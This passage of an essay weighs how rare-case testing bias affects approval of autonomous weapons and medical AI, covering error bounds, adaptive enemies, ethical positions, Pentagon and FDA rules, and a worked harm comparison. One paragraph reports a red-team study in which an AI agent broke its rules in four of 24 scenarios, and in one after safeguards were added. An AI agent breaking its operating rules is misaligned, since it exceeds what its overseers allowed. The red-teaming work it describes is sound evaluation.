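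The checkpoint system has an error rate of 2.06% in the original field mix. If half of the uniformed combatants disguise themselves and become hard cases, the rate rises to 15.7%. If all of them do, it rises to 29.4%. The rate rises because the mix changes, although the system is no worse than before. Improving its performance on uniformed combatants could speed up this change by giving them another reason to take off their uniforms.

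Any method that estimates the field mix from past encounters can fail when the enemy adapts. Reweighting uses last year's shares. Importance sampling needs the probability of each case, which the enemy can alter. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future surprises come from the same source as past ones, but an enemy may invent a new disguise because the old one has stopped working. Bishop and Povyakalo allow for growth of 10 percentage points, but a successful tactic can spread much further.

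A worst-class limit avoids the problem because it doesn't use the field mix. If the error rate is below some level in every class, it is below that level for any mix of those classes. In the Bishop–Povyakalo formula, this means letting each class make up as much as 100% of the field, so the bound depends only on the class with the fewest tests. For their 3,000 tests, the bound is 39% because class 3 has only six tests. With 600 tests in each of the five classes, it would be 0.5%. That is five times the bound for the expected mix, but it holds for any mix the enemy chooses.

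Intelligence about the enemy can reduce the number of tests needed by limiting how common disguised combatants could be. Disguised fighters can't easily bring artillery, for instance, and an army that needs to hold ground may have to keep many of its soldiers in the open. If disguised combatants could never exceed 20% of encounters, 600 error-free tests with them would be enough to keep the error bound at 0.1%, compared with 3,000 if there were no such limit.

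A worst-class limit covers only the classes on the list, and it treats each class as uniform. If "disguised combatant" includes ten disguises and the performer fails on only one, the class average may look fine, but the enemy will choose the disguise that works. Splitting the class into individual disguises doesn't help against one that nobody has thought of.

Red teams, which attack their own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does, can search for such disguises. Qi and colleagues used this approach on an AI agent in 24 scenarios. The agent broke the rules in four of them (16.7%) at first and in one (4.2%) after the team added safeguards. When the team tested 13 AI systems on 100 scenarios, the same safeguards improved all of them, and two achieved a perfect score. The second result is more convincing because it suggests that the safeguards did more than repair the cases that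 had revealed the faults.

Neither result is an error rate for the field, because the red team chose its scenarios to cause trouble. A tester can get a bound from red teams by counting attempts instead of encounters. Suppose 30 teams each spend a week independently designing a disguise, and the performer sees through all of them. By the rule of three, a comparable team has at most about a 10% chance of success. This bound doesn't depend on how often the enemy uses disguise.

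The bound applies only to an enemy who is no more capable than the red teams, and even that enemy can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one disguise that works. The enemy can then reuse that disguise until somebody notices.

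## Whether the bias is acceptable

People can agree on how large a sampling bias might be and still disagree about whether to use the system. Some accept the bias if the system is used only in the conditions it was tested in, others if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Some reject it wherever there is a duty to each person affected. Others would start small and correct errors as they appear.

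### Keeping to the tested conditions

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. It argues that the law of war's requirement to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets mainly governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. One of its examples is an anti-tank weapon that may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or may use it near one if the tanks matter enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. On this view, testing a weapon only on tanks is acceptable if it will be used only where all the vehicles are tanks.

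Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, is much more doubtful about such weapons, but reaches a similar conclusion about enemies who surrender, a rare case that machines may struggle to recognise. He thinks the most promising way around the problem is to confine the weapons to certain kinds of warfare. Tank crews typically surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and climbing out, which a machine could plausibly recognise. Infantry surrendering in a jungle are much harder to identify. In a post on a Red Cross blog, Bruun and Bo suggest a comparable limit for autonomous weapons, such as using them only against clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. Similarly, the REBAR team advises against deploying its drone near bystanders.

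Limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in fails if nobody notices when those conditions end. In 2003, Patriot crews trained for missile attacks kept the same habits when almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. No commander can keep a weapon away from a situation that nobody has foreseen. Disguise makes the problem worse, because guards who need a machine to recognise disguised fighters are unlikely to notice when such fighters begin to arrive.

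Defenders can reply that a machine can enforce many limits itself, using a clock, a map or a weather sensor. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for weapons that stay within the time, area and other limits their commanders intended, and that break off or ask an operator if they cannot. Sparrow adds that a person can identify the target just before launch. He calls this a tight leash, as when someone checks a few visible targets and then fires a fast weapon at them. A weapon on a long leash, such as an underwater vehicle that hunts warships over a wide area, attacks targets that nobody has checked individually.

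These replies work for conditions that an instrument or a person can check. A hospital program can read a patient's age in the record and exclude children from assessment, but it can't exclude an unusual presentation of a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet.

### Doing better than people

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. He cites a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. The officers ignored base rates, meaning how common each kind of aircraft was, and gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. If people ignore base rates, even an exercise with a perfectly representative mix of cases may not teach them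 what to expect.

Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, which is higher than CNA's figure of about half for Afghanistan. He wants armies to replace human control during an attack with certification beforehand. People would choose a lawful target and make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would decide this calmly, with time to gather information.

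But certification is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If those tests omitted disguised combatants, even a calm, unhurried officer could wrongly approve the weapon. Comparing the weapon with soldiers also requires testing both on the same rare cases. Trabucco and Heller (2022) themselves say in *Beyond the Ban* that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers is "completely absent" from the debate, and they use two scenarios to sketch the research needed. The simulated tests described earlier don't provide this comparison, because Drinkall's war game had no human group and the Australian experiment tested trainees but no machine working alone.

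Two copies of the same program will also judge the same image the same way, so both will miss a disguise or both will catch it. If two guards each have a 30% chance of missing it and judge independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. Guards who trained together aren't fully independent, but they probably differ more than copies of a program do.

Heller's side can answer that the missing comparison doesn't favor people either, since nobody has measured their error rates on these cases. An exercise full of rare cases may even make people look more accurate than they are at work. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, so software that only equalled them in the laboratory might beat them in the clinic. An exercise with too many armed strangers may instead make people look worse at sparing civilians. A fair comparison needs some long, quiet runs in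 which rare cases stay rare. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that machines do better is a reasonable hypothesis about some tasks but a poor basis for approving a particular weapon.

### Duties to each person

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that it understood this to mean substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. The United States is not a party, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

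A skewed test mix can leave people with too little doubt about a system's flags. As with the cancer-detection tool, a system whose flags are mostly correct in an exercise full of disguised fighters may raise mostly false alarms in a town where such fighters are rare. A soldier who learned to trust the flags in the exercise would have little doubt that a flagged person is a fighter, even when that person is probably a civilian.

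The presumption also suggests that a good average doesn't justify a mistake about an individual whom nobody assessed properly. Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet when it recognises surrender:

- the actual performance of soldiers, who are sometimes negligent;
- the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort;
- near-perfect recognition.

Heller argues that people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should choose the lowest standard, because a machine that meets it already reduces the harm of war. People who think attackers owe a duty to each enemy should demand at least reasonable effort. Otherwise a soldier who surrenders would receive less protection because the other side sent a robot. This is the main disagreement between Heller's position and the duty-based one, and more test data cannot resolve it.

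Bruun and Bo describe two ways in which gaps in the data can harm particular people. A system may mistake a civilian for a threat, for example because its designers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status without considering that many migrant workers use them. It may also fail to detect civilians, such as wheelchair users, who are missing from the data set. In the second case, a commander could correctly follow the rule on proportionate harm and still reach the wrong answer, because some of the people at risk were never counted. In Bruun and Bo's reading, the duty to take constant care arguably covers the diversity of the whole population. They also note that more representative data may require more surveillance of the people it is meant to protect.

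Sparrow considers asking every unit to carry an electronic surrender beacon, so that a machine would need to recognise only one signal. But a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to the machine, and insurgents would probably never have beacons. Like a thin data set, the rule would leave out people who don't match what the designers expected.

A strict duty to each person seems to forbid too much. Human soldiers don't achieve near-perfect recognition, and if we refuse a weapon that shoots fewer civilians because it might shoot different ones, more civilians die. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot who can't see that a soldier on the ground is badly wounded doesn't break the law by attacking him.

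The best reply is that the duty concerns effort as well as results. The pilot can't easily find out more, but an army that could have staged the missing cases in a week of testing and chose not to is responsible for its ignorance. Sparrow also argues that a low estimated risk before launch may not satisfy a duty to the particular person in danger. He remains undecided about weapons on a long leash, which seems fair because a duty of effort doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

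### Starting small and correcting errors

An exercise can include only cases that its designers thought of, so some errors will appear only in use. For this reason, a hospital might begin with one ward, or an army with one gate, and expand only after finding and correcting the early errors.

The recent Pentagon statement closest to this question is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement, on 30 September 2026, of a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the approach would let soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs learn, adapt and rapidly iterate. The announcement, as reported, is about adapting faster than an enemy and doesn't address errors that harm civilians.

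When a system is introduced gradually, some people are harmed before the improvements that protect others are made. The people harmed first are also likely to belong to the classes that the exercise left out. Unlike a patient asked to join a trial, a villager who walks past an army's gate usually can't refuse to take part. Small-scale use also leads to corrections only if someone looks for the errors. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a U.S. Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten officials are too few to estimate a rate for all the projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

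A silent trial reduces the risk of testing a system in the field. The system records what it would have done, while people make every decision as before. This works better for X-ray software than for a system screening people at a gate, because missed fighters often go unnoticed. A silent trial can't show how people will react to the system's advice.

Waiting also harms people if the present method is worse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth, in a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. That comparison is sound, but if nobody has measured the error rate on rare cases, commanders will tend to underestimate the risk of use, because most known failures occurred in ordinary cases.

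### Rules for weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The official commentary bases this review on the normal use that the state expects, so a rare case counts only if a reviewer expects it. The article sets no minimum number of tests and doesn't require the state to publish the result.

The United States reviews autonomous weapons under its own directive, which sets out guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures and requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. Commanders and operators must also use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive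 sets requirements but doesn't prohibit the development of any particular system. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are because the department has disclosed little about how it applies them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

U.S. law defines operational testing as field testing by typical users under realistic combat conditions, but it does not specify what share of the test cases should be rare ones. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Whether a test counts as realistic still depends on who chooses the cases, as the Patriot tests showed.

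The 2023 directive's requirements may no longer apply in full. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the directive as the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also ordered agencies to draw up standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and called for a plan that includes an AI test range.

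The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is stricter than someone who defends using a system only in its intended conditions would ask for, and a test that covers only those conditions can't show that the system meets it. In a letter about the update, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking them by mistake.

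The counter-drone memo goes furthest in shortening reviews. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. They must also reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. This saves time, but those commanders may encounter a different mix of cases in the field. A gun that shot down every test drone over a desert range might face hobby drones, birds and air ambulances near a city. The memo lets a service repeat a safety review if a material change creates new risk, so a repeat review depends largely on whether officials treat a new mix of cases as such a change. The Pentagon later issued a corrected copy of its counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone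 guidance*).

Military doctrine is moving toward less human involvement as well. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that targeting principles approved in April 2026 describe a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The principles also include new material on reducing civilian harm, and a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

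International rules may not fill the gap. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that the two countries secured the removal of two requirements from a draft text in UN negotiations. One was that a human verify targets chosen by AI, and the other was that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a U.S. Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, though the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

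### Rules for medical devices

In its guidance on computer-assisted detection, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of image-reading software use test sets enriched with disease, because it would take thousands of unselected scans to find enough cancers. The FDA recognises that enrichment can change how readers perform. Makers may also add unusually difficult cases, but the results are then a weaker guide to average performance in ordinary patients. These rules fit the evidence on prevalence well, but hospitals still have to work out how the software will perform on their own patients.

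After approval, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. European law also requires them to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance after sale.

Injury reports are a poor way to find rare cases that software has missed. When software overlooks a cancer, the patient goes home, and a doctor who finds the tumour two years later may never connect it with the software. Active monitoring can find such errors by comparing the software's old outputs with later diagnoses. Gradual use would require something much closer to active monitoring than to injury reporting.

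### A rule for deciding

A decision-maker needs to know the number of encounters, the harm each error does, an upper limit on the system's error rate for rare cases, and the same information about the alternative. For each class of case, let f be its share of the field mix, u the upper limit on the system's error rate, a the alternative's error rate and h the harm of one error. Over N encounters, the system causes at most NΣfuh of harm and the alternative causes NΣfah. If the aim is to minimise harm, the system is acceptable when NΣfuh is less than NΣfah.

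N cancels out of the comparison between the two options, but it still determines how soon errors are discovered and how much total harm results. People might find that total intolerable under either option.

The figures in the next two examples are invented. In the first, an army considers replacing the guards at a gate with an automated weapon. Each year 100,000 civilians pass through, and 500 of them carry something that looks like a weapon. Guards wrongly kill 2% of those 500 and one in 10,000 of the other civilians. The automated weapon would kill one in 50,000 of the others. It made no mistakes in 100 staged encounters with people carrying such objects, so by the rule of three its error rate on them is at most about 3%. Guards and the automated weapon stop attackers equally well.

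In the second example, a hospital is considering using software instead of emergency doctors to read X-rays at night. Either way, a radiologist checks every image in the morning. Each year the images include 2,000 urgent findings with a typical appearance and 40 with a rare one. The emergency doctors miss 10% of the typical findings and 30% of the rare ones. The software misses 4% of the typical findings. It missed 10 of 30 rare ones in tests, so its true miss rate for these could be as high as 50%. A miss causes serious harm to one in 100 patients with a typical finding and one in ten with a rare one.

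| Expected harm per year | Ordinary cases | Rare cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, guards (deaths) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Gate, weapon (deaths, at most) | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| X-rays, doctors (serious harms) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| X-rays, software (serious harms, at most) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Both systems would be acceptable if they only had to do better than people. At the gate, the weapon saves eight ordinary passers-by a year, so its error rate on look-alikes could be as high as 3.6% before it did more harm than the guards. About 83 look-alike cases without an error are enough to show that the rate is no higher than this. But the comparison also needs an equally reliable error rate for the guards. If their 2% came from three errors in 150 staged cases, the true rate might be only about 0.5%. The guards would then cause about 13 deaths a year, and the weapon's limit of 17 would no longer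 show that it is safer.

Someone who believes we have a duty to each person would reject both systems as they stand, because people in the rare class might be worse off. On a modest version of this view, the weapon's error rate on look-alikes must be no higher than the guards' 2%, which takes about 150 error-free cases to show. The two views therefore differ by fewer than 70 staged encounters, and an army would have little excuse for skipping them. Someone who held a stricter version would reject the weapon after any number of tests, because nobody would have judged the particular person it shot.

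Combining people and machines could satisfy both views. If the weapon could fire only when a guard independently agreed, it would cause at most about 12 wrongful deaths a year, although more attackers might get through. At the hospital, a doctor and the software could each read every image and raise an alarm if either saw something. The miss rate for rare findings would be no higher than the doctor's 30%, but there would be more false alarms. Both arrangements depend on people judging for themselves, and Heller cites studies in which people trusted automated systems too readily, even after warnings that the systems could be wrong. In those studies, people trusted more accurate systems even more readily.

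Using the weapon only in the conditions it was tested in would help at the gate if, for example, all the look-alikes were farm workers who passed during an eight-week harvest. With guards on duty for those weeks and the weapon for the rest of the year, the expected number of wrongful deaths would be about 13. If the harvest began a week early and nobody noticed, about 62 farm workers would face the weapon. It would kill at most two of them, while guards would have killed about one. If nobody had tested the weapon on look-alikes, its error rate on them could be anything up to 100%, and it might kill all 62.

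Gradual use is much easier to defend at the hospital than at the gate. If the software really missed half of the rare findings, the morning checks would reveal about ten misses in six months, and about one patient would suffer serious harm, whereas ten errors at the gate would mean ten deaths. Starting with a twentieth of the traffic would reduce the danger, but the army would also learn less. If the weapon's true error rate on look-alikes were 3%, it would still have about a 47% chance of shooting none of them in the first year, and the army might then expand its use.

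Cases that nobody anticipated could matter more than all these figures. If one passer-by in 1,000 belonged to a class that nobody had listed, the weapon might wrongly kill up to 100 more people a year. The guards' limit would rise by the same amount, since nobody has tested them on such people either. The army then couldn't use the rule to choose between the two, and would have to judge whether a guard or the weapon is more likely to hold fire when faced with something new.
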